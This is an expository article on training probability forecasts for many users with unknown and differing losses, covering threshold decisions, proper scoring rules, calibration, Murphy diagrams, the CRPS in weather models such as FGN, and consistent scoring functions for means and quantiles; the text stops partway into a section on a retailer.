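# Training predictive models for users with unknown and differing loss functions

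## How one forecast feeds many different decisions

A predictive model estimates how likely an outcome is, and people or other programs use the estimate to decide what to do. The developer usually trains the model once, adjusting it until its estimates score well on past cases under some numerical measure of error. When a single known user will act on the estimates, the developer can pick a measure that matches what that user stands to lose. But often the model has many users with different stakes, and the developer will never meet them. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have proposed several conflicting answers to what the developer should train the model to do in that case.

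Weather forecasting is an old example. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella and a regional governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city ahead of a possible hurricane. Both may rely on the same weather service. In medicine, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, imagine a company that sells many clinics the same model, which estimates the probability of various skin diseases from an image of a lesion. The clinics offer different treatments, so the same mistake leads to different losses. A single clinic's losses also change when a new treatment arrives. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, add the example of language and vision models, which can report the probability that an answer contains an error. Each user then decides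 whether to trust the answer or look for help.

### Reports, actions and losses

Each case has an outcome y, which equals 1 if some event happens and 0 if it does not. The features x are the information the model receives about the case beforehand, such as air pressure or a photograph. Among cases with the same features, the event happens with a true probability p*(x), or p* for short. The model's report p(x) is its estimate of that probability.

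A user reads the report and chooses an action a. The user's loss function ℓ(a, y) measures how bad each action is under each outcome (economists more often use its negative, a utility function). The user doesn't know y yet, so a user who trusts the report treats p as the true probability that y = 1 and takes the action with the lowest expected loss, p·ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − p)·ℓ(a, 0). This action is called the best response to the report.

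Regret is the extra loss a user suffers compared with a stated alternative, so its size depends on the alternative. The most demanding alternative is the best response to the true probability p*. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) uses a less demanding one, the best response to the event's overall frequency.

The set-up does not cover every decision. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, assume that a user's loss depends only on the action and the outcome. The action must also not change the outcome's probability. Carrying an umbrella does not affect the chance of rain, but some decisions do affect the outcome being forecast.

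### The threshold rule

Many decisions come down to two actions: take a precaution or do nothing. Suppose the precaution costs C whatever happens, and that it avoids a loss L if the event occurs. Acting then costs C. Doing nothing costs pL in expectation. The best response is to act when pL exceeds C, that is, when

p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the user's threshold, θ. If the precaution would prevent only part of the damage, L stands for that part, since the user suffers the rest either way.

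*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for medical treatment from the benefit B of treating a patient who has the disease and the harm H of treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when pB exceeds (1 − p)H, so the threshold is H/(H + B). Setting H = C and B = L − C gives C/L again. A person's threshold also shows how they weigh errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he counts a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Another patient with the same risk may well choose differently.

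Now suppose a model predicts a 20% probability when the true probability is 35%. Three users can each avoid a loss of 100 by acting, which costs them 10, 30 and 50 respectively.

| Cost of acting | Threshold | Action on the report (20%) | Best action given the truth (35%) | Regret against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | act | act | 0 |
| 30 | 30% | do nothing | act | 5 |
| 50 | 50% | do nothing | do nothing | 0 |

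Only the middle user makes the wrong decision. That user does nothing and faces an expected loss of 35, but acting would have reduced it to 30. The other two make the same decisions they would have made with the true probability, because their thresholds do not lie between 20% and 35%.

In general, a two-action user's regret relative to acting on the true probability p* is L·|p* − θ| when the threshold θ lies between the report and p*, and zero otherwise. The size of the model's error alone is therefore a poor guide to the user's regret. A report of 29% would cost the middle user the same 5 as the report of 20%, while a report of 31% would cost nothing. A report of 55% would also cost the middle user nothing, but the user with the 50% threshold would pay 50 to avoid an expected loss of 35.

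How much users' thresholds differ is partly an empirical question, and forecasters tend to report results over a range of thresholds. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI weather model, did so because the cost-loss ratio can differ a great deal between users. In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of power cuts caused by weather, forecasts were worth most to a utility with a ratio of 0.022, which is close to the frequency of the event. This is expected in theory, because the base rate alone gives the least guidance to a utility whose threshold is near it.

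A model that outputs only yes or no applies the same threshold for every user. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared Aardvark, an AI model that gives a single yes-or-no forecast, with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that gives users a probability. One day ahead, the yes-or-no forecast beat climatology (acting on historical frequencies) only for users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble beat it for ratios from 0.01 to 0.89. The two systems differ in more than format, so format may not explain the whole gap. But Palmer and Richardson had found a similar pattern at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, where the single high-resolution forecast had no value for users with very low or very high ratios.

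### Proper losses and calibration

To train a model that reports probabilities, a developer needs a loss on reports, which compares a report p directly with the outcome y. Such a loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the report equals the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Two strictly proper losses dominate practice:

- Brier loss: (y − p)²
- Logarithmic loss: −log p if y = 1, and −log(1 − p) if y = 0

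For the Brier loss, the property follows from simple algebra. If the forecast is p and the true probability is p*, the expected loss is p*·(1 − p)² + (1 − p*)·p², which equals (p − p*)² + p*·(1 − p*). The second term does not depend on p, so the expected loss is lowest only when p = p*. Forecasting 20% when the true probability is 35% raises the expected Brier loss by 0.0225 and the expected logarithmic loss by about 0.061 (using natural logarithms).

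The absolute error |y − p| is not proper. If the true probability is 35%, a forecaster minimizes the expected error by reporting zero. Brier proposed his loss because he was worried about this kind of distortion. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that scoring schemes led forecasters to "hedge" or play the system, and he looked for a score that would give them no reason to report anything other than what they believed.

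Calibration is a different test, which a model passes if events it gives probability p occur with frequency p. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Brier checked 85 forecasts this way and found that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

Calibration is easy and does not by itself make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on three days in ten and a forecaster says 30% every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but tells nobody which days will be wet. The user who pays 10 to avoid a loss of 100 takes the precaution every day, which costs 10 a day instead of the average of 3 with perfect foresight. The user who pays 50 never takes it and loses an average of 30 a day instead of 15. Brier scored a set of ten forecasts with the same frequency of rain. On his scale, which is twice the modern one, the actual forecasts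 scored 0.19, and a constant 30% would have scored 0.42.

A model whose reports do vary can have the same weakness. It compresses many features into one number, so two groups of patients with quite different risks may get the same number. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out that recalibrating the number cannot recover the information lost this way, and that calibration checks alone will not reveal that it is missing. A proper loss does reflect the missing information, because the loss is lower when a model correctly separates high-risk from low-risk cases.

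### Every user brings a proper loss

The losses that users suffer and the losses that statisticians use for scoring turn out to be the same kind of object. Take any user with a loss function ℓ, and let a(p) be that user's best response to report p. Define a loss on reports by charging the model whatever the user ends up paying:

S(p, y) = ℓ(a(p), y).

S is proper. Suppose the true probability is q. By definition, a(q) has the lowest expected loss of any action when the probability is q, so it does at least as well as a(p) for any other report p. Reporting q therefore minimises the expected value of S. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this as a lemma and show that the user's regret equals the regret measured in S.

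Conversely, every proper loss is the induced loss of some decision problem. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves this for any number of outcomes by constructing a user whose action is to name a probability and who incurs the given loss. Because the loss is proper, naming the reported probability is a best response, so the user's induced loss is the given one. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) states the same correspondence between decision problems with bounded payoffs and bounded proper losses.

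If we measure costs in units of L and subtract the cost the user would incur even with perfect foresight, the two-action user's induced loss becomes the threshold loss, which is θ if the report exceeds θ and the event does not occur, 1 − θ if the report is at most θ and the event does occur, and zero otherwise. This loss is proper but far from strictly proper. For example, when the true probability is 90%, a report of 31% is as good as a report of 90% for a user with a threshold of 30%.

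Each user's loss thus tests the model only at the probability where that user's decision changes, so users can disagree about which of two imperfect models is better. If the true probability is 35%, the user who pays 30 prefers a model that reports 55% to one that reports 20%, and the user who pays 50 prefers the reverse. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) found such disagreement between real weather models. It compared a physics-based model with a machine-learning one on simulated decisions about frost protection, heat protection and how much wind power to promise the grid. The better model could change even between tasks that looked alike. The paper used invented but plausible cost functions because Raeth and Ludwig found no published ones, so its results show that rankings can flip, but not how often they flip for actual farmers or grid operators.

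Accuracy, the share of cases a model classifies correctly, suits a user who considers a false alarm and a miss equally bad. With a cut-off of one half, it gives the same ranking as the threshold loss with θ = 1/2, which weights the two errors equally. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them. They argue that the two errors are equally bad in few real decisions. A model for unknown users needs to do well on many proper losses at once.

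### What true probabilities would settle

If the model reported p* itself, no user could do better with the same features, because every best-responding user induces a proper loss and every proper loss is lowest in expectation at the true probability. Users would still incur losses because the outcome would remain uncertain, as when the chance of rain is 35%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) illustrates this with AI answers that someone may send for review before release. Forecasting the true probability of a fault gives the lowest attainable expense at every review cost, but that expense is still above zero.

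Gibbs and Tibshirani work out what happens when the reports fall short of the truth. Let E|p − p*| be the average gap between report and true probability over all cases, and consider every proper loss with values between 0 and 1. The worst-off user's regret against the truth then satisfies

(1/210)·(E|p − p*|)² ≤ worst regret ≤ 2·E|p − p*|.

If the report were true, no action would beat the user's best response to it. The event's true probability differs from the report by |p − p*|. When losses lie within a range of one, this can change the difference in expected loss between two actions by at most 2|p − p*|, which gives the upper bound. The proof of the lower bound considers users whose decision thresholds are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Wherever the report and the truth are far enough apart, at least one threshold falls between them, and the user with that threshold chooses the wrong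 action. These users' regrets add up to about half the average gap between report and truth, less a small correction, and the worst-off user has at least an equal share of that total. A smaller gap requires more closely spaced thresholds, which also makes the share smaller, so the lower bound scales with the square of the average gap.

When the average gap is 0.1, the bounds allow a worst regret anywhere from about 0.00005 to 0.2. Much of this range reflects real differences between cases, because each user has only one threshold. If the true probability is always 35% and the report is always 20%, a user with a threshold just above 20% loses almost 0.15 (in units of the avoidable loss) each time. If instead the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the reports run 0.1 too high, a user with a threshold of 50% errs only when the true probability is between 40% and 50%. This happens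 in a tenth of cases, with an average loss of 0.05 in each, so the overall loss is 0.005. The worst regret can still go to zero only if the average gap does.

Closing that gap is the hard part. If a developer can assume only that p* changes gradually as the features change, no method can guarantee an average gap that shrinks faster than n^(−1/(k+2)), where n is the number of training cases and k is the number of features. Gibbs and Tibshirani cite this classical result. At that rate, halving the gap takes 8 times as much data with one feature, 4,096 times as much with ten, and more than four million times as much with twenty. A photograph has many thousands of features. Real problems often have more structure than this worst case, and trained models exploit it, but a developer cannot promise unknown users that the structure is there.

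The main proposals differ in what they substitute for the true probabilities. One is to train a model on a strictly proper loss to report full probabilities, and rely on their general quality to serve every user. Another is to report a named quantity, such as the mean or the 90th percentile of the outcome, and train on a loss that is lowest when the report equals that quantity. A developer who has some idea of the decisions ahead can choose a loss that emphasizes them, much as Flores and colleagues evaluate models by averaging regret over only a plausible range of cost ratios. Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, requires reports to be right on average within each set of cases where a given user would take the same action. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that works for every loss in a family, in the sense that choosing the best action given its predictions does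 nearly as well as the best member of a chosen class of alternatives.

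## Reporting full probabilities trained on a strictly proper loss

Most developers of yes-or-no models train on a strictly proper loss, usually log loss, and publish the resulting probabilities. Logistic regression and neural-network classifiers normally work this way. Each user then chooses a decision threshold based on their own losses. The developer doesn't need to know about biopsies or evacuations, and a clinic that gets a new treatment can change its threshold without asking for a new model.

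The Brier and logarithmic losses are weighted sums of the losses of users who choose between two actions, so minimizing either one minimizes the combined loss of a whole population of such users. If a model comes close enough to the lowest attainable loss, every user's own loss will also be close to the lowest that user could attain. Both facts follow from Leonard Savage's 1971 description of proper losses.

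### Savage's concave curve

Suppose a model reports p and the true probability is p*. Under a loss S, the expected loss is p*·S(p, 1) + (1 − p*)·S(p, 0). For a fixed p, this is a straight line in p*. Let G(p) be its value at p* = p, which is the expected loss when the report is correct.

If S is proper, no report does better than the truth, so the line for report p touches the curve G at p and never passes below it. A curve that has such a line at every point is concave, meaning that it bends downward. Where G is smooth, the line is its tangent, and so

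expected loss = G(p) + (p* − p)·G′(p).

Savage also proved the converse, that the tangents of any concave curve between 0 and 1 define a proper loss. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, state the result in this form. Other authors flip the signs and use a convex curve.

The excess loss, meaning the extra expected loss from a wrong report, is the vertical gap between the curve and its tangent at the report, measured at the true probability. For the Brier loss, the curve is G(p) = p(1 − p). If the report is 20% and the truth is 35%, the tangent has height 0.25 at 35% and the curve has height 0.2275, so the gap is the 0.0225 found earlier.

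For a two-action user with threshold θ, the curve rises with constant slope 1 − θ until p reaches θ, then falls with constant slope −θ. It bends only at θ, where the slope drops by 1. If the report and the truth are on the same side of θ, they share a tangent and the gap is zero.

### Proper losses as sums of threshold losses

Tents of different sizes, with corners in different places, add up to any concave curve. To see how much of each tent a given loss contains, let w(θ) = −G″(θ), the rate at which the slope of G falls at θ. Setting the truth to 1 and then to 0 in Savage's formula gives

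S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)·G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − p·G′(p).

Differentiating with respect to p cancels most of the terms. The slope of S(p, 1) is −(1 − p)·w(p), and the slope of S(p, 0) is p·w(p). If a report that is certain and correct costs nothing, integrating these slopes gives

S(p, 1) = ∫ (1 − θ)·w(θ) dθ, over θ from p to 1,

S(p, 0) = ∫ θ·w(θ) dθ, over θ from 0 to p.

Each integral adds up threshold losses. When the event occurs, the users who failed to act are those whose thresholds are at or above the report, and each loses 1 − θ. When it does not occur, the users who acted needlessly are those whose thresholds are below the report, and each loses θ. S is therefore the sum of all users' threshold losses, weighted by w(θ). Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, trace this representation to work from 1966 and to a 1989 paper by Mark Schervish, and extend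 it to forecasts of means and other quantities.

The same scheme works for a user with more than two actions. Suppose a flood would cost a factory 100. Sandbags cost 6 and reduce the damage to 40, while moving the stock costs 22 and prevents all damage. The factory's best action is to do nothing if the probability of a flood is below 10%, use sandbags between 10% and 40%, and move the stock above 40%. The slope of G falls by 60 at 10% and by 40 at 40%. Apart from costs that even perfect foresight could not avoid, the factory's loss is 60 times the threshold loss at 10% plus 40 times the threshold loss at 40%. If the reported probability is 5% and the true probability is 35%, the factory does nothing and its expected loss is 35, compared with 20 if it had used sandbags. The regret of 15 is 60 times the distance from 10% to 35%.

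### Which users the common losses favor

For the Brier loss, G″ is −2 everywhere, so the weight is a constant 2. Integrating 2(1 − θ) from p to 1 recovers the loss (1 − p)², and integrating 2θ from 0 to p recovers p². For the logarithmic loss, the weight is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). The first integrand is then 1/θ, which integrates to −log p, and the second is 1/(1 − θ), which integrates to −log(1 − p).

The table also includes the boosting loss, one of Painsky and Wornell's examples. This loss is 2√((1 − p)/p) when the event occurs and 2√(p/(1 − p)) when it does not.

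| Loss | Weight at θ | At 1% | At 10% | At 50% | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | 1/(θ(1 − θ)) | 101 | 11.1 | 4 | infinite |
| Boosting | 1/(θ(1 − θ))^(3/2) | 1,015 | 37 | 8 | infinite |

The total weight is S(1, 0) + S(0, 1), so it can be found without integrating w. This works because the loss from reporting 0 when the event occurs is the integral of (1 − θ)·w(θ) over all thresholds, the loss from reporting 1 when it does not occur is the integral of θ·w(θ), and the two add up to the integral of w. The total is 1 + 1 = 2 for the Brier loss and θ + (1 − θ) = 1 for a single threshold loss. This sum is a useful check because published constants depend on how the losses are scaled. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) doubles every threshold loss, so its total weight for the Brier loss is 1.

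A developer who trains on the Brier loss thus serves users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each with the same avoidable loss at stake. The logarithmic loss gives far more weight to users whose thresholds are close to 0 or 1. For instance, the utility with a cost-loss ratio of 0.022 has a weight of about 46 under the logarithmic loss, compared with 2 under the Brier loss. Thresholds between 0.01% and 0.1% have a total weight of about 2.3 under the logarithmic loss, more than the Brier loss gives to all thresholds combined.

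If a model reports a probability of zero and the event happens, the logarithmic loss is infinite. Whether such a severe penalty is desirable is disputed. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that the rule treats such a report as "an unforgivable sin" and called that value judgment unacceptable. But a user who can avoid a catastrophe by accepting a thousandth of the loss it would cause would have good reason to care whether its probability is zero or half a percent. Selten's objection is persuasive only if such users are rare or have little at stake.

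The choice of strictly proper loss matters when a model cannot match the true probabilities and greater accuracy in one range of probabilities means less in another. A developer can weight these ranges to suit the expected users, but using a default loss also assumes something about who they are.

### Comparing models for every user at once

Since every proper loss is a sum of threshold losses, a developer can compare two models by plotting each one's average threshold loss against θ. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who drew similar ones in 1977. If one model's curve is below the other's at every threshold, it has a lower average loss under every proper loss, and hence for every user who best-responds to the reports. On a finite test set, the developer only needs to check the probabilities the two models reported and the points just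 below them, because the difference between the curves is a straight line between consecutive reported probabilities. The area under a model's curve is half its Brier score, or the full score if the threshold losses are doubled.

Ehm and colleagues compared two sets of probabilities that the United States economy was in recession in each of 186 quarters. One came from a survey of professional forecasters and the other from a statistical model based on the gap between long- and short-term interest rates. The survey had the lower loss at every threshold, and at low thresholds the confidence band for the difference excluded zero. The survey did better partly because the professionals could use news from within the quarter. Judging by this record, a bank and a pension fund with different stakes would both have done better with the survey.

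Dimitriadis and colleagues examined one-day-ahead solar flare forecasts that several agencies issued in 2016 and 2017. The curve of the American agency NOAA lay below that of the Korean Space Weather Agency throughout. But the Korean forecasts and those of Trinity College Dublin ranked differently under the two standard losses. The Korean forecasts had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, but their logarithmic score was infinite, against 0.587 for Dublin.

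The curves can cross for most pairs of forecasters. In an artificial data set of ten forecasters and 21 events, which Ehm and colleagues took from earlier work, one forecaster dominated the other in only 3 of the 45 pairs. If two forecasters each report the true probability given their own information, and one has all the information that the other has, the better-informed one is at least as good for every user. Real models seldom meet these conditions, so a better average score does not by itself show that every user gains.

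### How much log loss controls

Painsky and Wornell prove that the logarithmic loss has a further advantage. For any loss S in a broad class, there is a constant C such that, whatever the report and the truth,

excess of S ≤ C × excess logarithmic loss.

A developer who brings the excess logarithmic loss close to zero therefore does the same for every loss in the class. Each loss in the class must be strictly proper, have three continuous derivatives, be convex in the report for each outcome, and equal zero when the report is certain and correct. It must also meet a technical condition which ensures that errors about impossible events do not count.

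The theorem follows from the weights that proper losses put on thresholds. A user with threshold θ has regret |p* − θ| when θ lies between the reported probability and the true probability p*. The excess of any proper loss is the integral of |p* − θ|·w(θ) over those thresholds, where w(θ) is the weight the loss puts on θ. If one loss has at most C times the weight of another at every threshold, its excess is at most C times as large.

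Convexity then limits the weight. The slope of S(p, 0) is p·w(p), and by convexity this slope cannot fall as p rises. Below one half, p·w(p) is therefore at most ½·w(½), so w(p) is at most w(½)/(2p). The same reasoning for S(p, 1) limits w(p) to w(½)/(2(1 − p)) above one half. The logarithmic weight, 1/(p(1 − p)), is greater than both 1/p and 1/(1 − p), so C = w(½)/2 is large enough. For the Brier loss this gives C = 1, though C = ½ is enough because the logarithmic weight is always at least 4, twice the Brier weight.

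The reverse inequality fails. Reporting zero for an event with a true probability of 1% adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier loss but makes the expected logarithmic loss infinite.

The conditions exclude even some smooth proper losses, such as the boosting loss. When the event occurs, this loss is not convex for reports above 75%. Its weight also grows faster than the logarithmic weight near 0 and 1, so no constant C works.

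More importantly for unknown users, the theorem does not cover a single user who chooses between two actions, because that user's loss jumps at the threshold where they switch actions and so is neither smooth nor convex. Suppose the truth is 51%, the report is 49%, and the user loses 1 for each wrong guess. The user guesses wrong 51% of the time instead of 49%, a regret of 0.02, which is 25 times the excess logarithmic loss of about 0.0008. This ratio grows without limit as the truth and the report both approach one half. *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (Painsky and Wornell, 2018), a shorter conference version, lists a constant of 1 for this loss, which the example rules out. The theorem protects populations of users whose thresholds are well spread, but it does not protect each member to the same degree.

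Painsky and Wornell also tried the idea on 33,134 rain forecasts that the Australian Bureau of Meteorology issued over three days in April 2016. It rained in 9% of cases. The Bureau's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0676 and an infinite logarithmic score, because it sometimes rained after a forecast of zero probability. Painsky and Wornell passed each forecast through a two-parameter logistic curve, fitted to January's data by minimizing the logarithmic loss. This reduced the logarithmic score to 0.234 and left the Brier score almost unchanged at 0.0675, so users whom the Brier loss represents were about as well off as before.

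The third measure in this test reveals little. It is the share of wrong forecasts when a reported chance of 35% or more counts as a forecast of rain. This share was 0.0898 before the revision and 0.0901 after, and never forecasting rain would have done about as well. The measure is also not proper, because it counts misses and false alarms equally, and a user for whom the two are equally bad would set the cut-off at 50% rather than 35%.

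### A ceiling on any one user's regret

A guarantee for individual users does exist, but it is weaker and involves a square root. For any user whose losses lie between 0 and 1, the upper bound from Gibbs and Tibshirani limits the average regret against the truth to 2·E|p − p*|. The 2 is the largest total weight that such a user's induced loss can have, by the shortcut above. The average of a quantity is never more than the square root of the average of its square, and the excess Brier loss is the average of (p − p*)². Hence

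regret against the truth ≤ 2·√(excess Brier loss).

An excess Brier loss of 0.0025 has a square root of 0.05, so no such user can lose more than an extra 0.10 per decision on average. This limit can be reached. If a model always reports slightly less than 50% and the true probability is always 55%, the excess Brier loss is about 0.0025. A user who loses 1 for each wrong guess will then guess that the event won't happen, and will be wrong 55% of the time instead of 45%. For a user whose induced loss is a single threshold loss, the total weight is 1, so the limit is 0.05.

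The corresponding bound for log loss comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. For two outcomes, it states that the excess logarithmic loss is at least 2(p − p*)². The weights give the same result, because the logarithmic weight is at least twice the Brier weight everywhere. Substituting it into the previous bound gives

regret against the truth ≤ √(2 × excess logarithmic loss).

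An excess logarithmic loss of 0.005 thus also guarantees a regret of at most 0.10. Both bounds are proportional to the square root of the excess loss, so halving either bound requires cutting the excess loss by three quarters.

The logarithmic bound does not depend on the number of outcomes, so the same excess loss gives the same guarantee for a classifier with a thousand categories as for one with two. If a model gives probabilities for many skin diseases and a user's losses lie between 0 and 1, the user's regret in a single case is at most the sum of the absolute errors in those probabilities. Pinsker's inequality in its general form limits this sum to the square root of twice the excess logarithmic loss. The threshold representation, however, relies on a family of simple losses, and Ehm and colleagues conclude from older results in convex analysis that no similar family appears feasible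 for three or more outcomes. A Murphy diagram therefore cannot cover every user of such a classifier.

These ceilings depend on the excess, which a developer cannot observe in practice. The average Brier loss on test data is the excess plus the average of p*(1 − p*), which no forecaster could avoid, and test data alone are not enough to separate the two. Almost all of the Bureau's score of 0.0676 could be unavoidable. Without further information, a developer could promise only that regret is at most 2·√0.0676 = 0.52, which is of little use to someone whose losses range from 0 to 1. Comparing models is easier, because the unavoidable part cancels. If one model's expected Brier score is 0.01 lower than another's on the same cases, its excess is also 0.01 lower.

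### Numerical outcomes

Temperature, wind speed and demand are numbers, and users care about different levels of them. A fruit grower may worry about temperatures below −2 °C and a road authority about temperatures below zero. A model can serve both by reporting a whole distribution. Let F(z) be the reported probability that the outcome will be at most z. For each level z this is an ordinary yes-or-no forecast, which the Brier loss can score. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier losses over all levels:

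CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The score is strictly proper for a single numerical outcome. Ehm and colleagues show that it is also twice the sum of the threshold losses of users at every combination of a level z and a cost-loss ratio θ, all with equal weight. Minimizing it serves a very broad population, though a low total still permits a sizeable error over a narrow range of levels, which may be the range that one user cares about.

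A second formula makes the score easy to compute from a sample of possible outcomes. It is the average distance between the sampled values and the actual outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the sample. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 10° and 14°, and the temperature turns out to be 12°. The average distance to the outcome is 2. Two draws differ by 4 half of the time and by 0 otherwise, so half their average distance is 1. The score is 2 − 1 = 1. The first term rewards values close to the outcome, and the second rewards spread. Without the second term, the model would do best to put every draw at the median. For a forecast of a single value, the score is the absolute error.

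*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a global weather model that Google DeepMind trained directly on this score. The model predicts the weather six hours ahead and feeds its output back in to extend the forecast to 15 days. For each forecast, FGN takes in 32 random numbers, and different draws produce different possible futures. In training, the network makes two forecasts for each case. The score for each variable at each location is the two forecasts' average distance from the actual value minus half the distance between them, and the loss is the average of these scores. The finished system combines four separately trained networks.

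Alet and colleagues compared FGN with GenCast, DeepMind's earlier model, on the weather of 2023. FGN had a better CRPS in 99.9% of combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, by 6.5% on average. To see whether users would benefit, they also calculated relative economic value across a range of cost-loss ratios. This value is 0 for a user who acts on historical frequencies and 1 for a user with perfect forecasts. FGN had a higher value than GenCast for wind speeds above the 99.99th percentile, and about the same value for equally extreme temperatures. Its forecasts of where tropical cyclones would pass had a higher value at almost every ratio at which either model had any value. The improvement was especially large at low ratios, which matter most for cyclone preparations.

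The training loss explains only part of FGN's gains over GenCast. FGN is also larger, with about 180 million parameters in each of its four networks compared with GenCast's 57 million in total. The two also generate forecasts differently, since GenCast is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in many steps. But a single smaller network, trained on the same score without the later training on multi-step forecasts, still beat GenCast on almost every measure. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also reports that its CRPS-trained model, AIFS-CRPS, was more accurate in tests than diffusion-based models.

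FGN's training loss scores each location and variable separately, but some users need to know how they vary together. Suppose that two wind farms each have a 10% chance of a calm day. The chance that both are calm on the same day could be anything from zero to 10%, and a grid operator who relies on both needs to know that chance. A low CRPS at each site does not guarantee a good estimate of it. Alet and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they found that FGN still did well on combined quantities. Its CRPS for averages over areas of various sizes was 8.7% better than GenCast's. They suggest the reason is that FGN uses the same 32 random numbers at every location, which makes it easier for the network to learn realistic weather patterns than to vary each location independently. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the network's design, and another model with an equally good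 CRPS at every site could badly misestimate the chance that both farms are calm.

The developer also has to decide how much weight to give each variable in the loss. Alet and colleagues gave smaller weights to some variables, including humidity high in the atmosphere, and FGN's forecasts of that humidity sometimes contained a faint honeycomb pattern that matched the network's internal grid. For a user who depends on high-altitude humidity, the weighting matters as much as the choice of a proper loss.

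## Asking for a named quantity such as a mean or a quantile

Many users need a single number rather than a full distribution, such as the sales figure a shop plans around or the risk figure a bank holds capital against. A developer can train a model to produce such a number directly, but must first decide which number to predict, because the best single forecast is undefined until someone specifies how bad each kind of error is.

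In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) used a simulation to show what goes wrong when forecasters aren't asked for a named quantity. Three forecasters predict the daily value of a volatile asset, which averages 1 in the long run. The statistician knows how the data are generated and reports the true mean for each day. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. The table gives their average errors over 100,000 days. Relative error is the size of the error divided by the forecast.

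| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Statistician told the measure in advance | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist wins on relative error, although neither knows anything about the day ahead. This happens because each measure has a different best report. The mean minimizes expected squared error, the median minimizes expected absolute error, and 2.366 times the mean minimizes expected relative error. For these skewed data, the median is only 0.455 times the mean. A statistician who knows the measure can adjust the report accordingly, and then wins or ties for first in every column.

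Under absolute percentage error, which divides the error by the outcome instead, the best report on these data is a number as close to zero as possible. Yet in three surveys from 1995 to 2007, between 44% and 52% of responding businesses used this measure.

Gneiting concludes that a point forecast is meaningful only if the forecaster knows beforehand either the scoring function that someone will apply or the functional they want. A scoring function S(r, y) is the penalty for reporting r when the outcome is y. A functional is a single summary of a probability distribution, such as its mean or its 90th percentile. A developer who doesn't know the users' losses can still pick a functional and tell everyone which one it is.

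### Losses that fit a mean or a quantile

The training loss then has to match the functional. A scoring function is consistent for a functional if its expected value is lowest when the report equals that functional of the true distribution, and strictly consistent if every other report gives a higher expected value. A functional is elicitable if it has at least one strictly consistent scoring function. "Consistent" and "strictly consistent" are the equivalents for single-number reports of "proper" and "strictly proper" for probabilities.

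Under mild smoothness conditions, the scoring functions consistent for the mean are exactly those of the form

S(r, y) = φ(y) − φ(r) − φ′(r)·(y − r),

where φ is a convex curve. This is Savage's construction turned upside down: the penalty is the gap between the curve and its tangent at the report, measured at the outcome. Squared error comes from φ(y) = y². For positive quantities, φ(y) = −log y gives y/r − log(y/r) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast.

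The α-quantile is the level that the outcome stays below with probability α, so the 80th percentile is the 0.8-quantile. Its consistent scoring functions have the form

S(r, y) = (1[y ≤ r] − α)·(g(r) − g(y)),

where 1[y ≤ r] is the same kind of indicator as in the CRPS, and g never decreases. The usual choice, g(y) = y, gives the quantile loss, which charges 1 − α for each unit by which the forecast is too high and α for each unit by which it is too low. At α = ½ this is half the absolute error. Murphy diagrams, which Ehm and colleagues extend to both families, can compare these forecasts too.

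As with proper losses, the choice of loss within a family matters when the model is imperfect. Suppose that mean sales are 2 in a small shop and 100 in a large one. Model A reports 4 and 100, while model B reports 2 and 110. Model A adds 4 to the expected squared error and model B adds 100, so A is better under squared error. Under the ratio-based loss, A adds 0.193 and B adds 0.004, so B is better. The small shop's owner can't tell from a label saying "this model predicts the mean" that the developer trained the model mainly to get large shops right.

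### A retailer facing two wholesale prices

Gneiting also points out that the scoring functions consistent for a functional are the same as the losses for which that functional is the best action. Publishing a mean therefore suits users whose losses make the mean the best action, but many ordinary losses do not.

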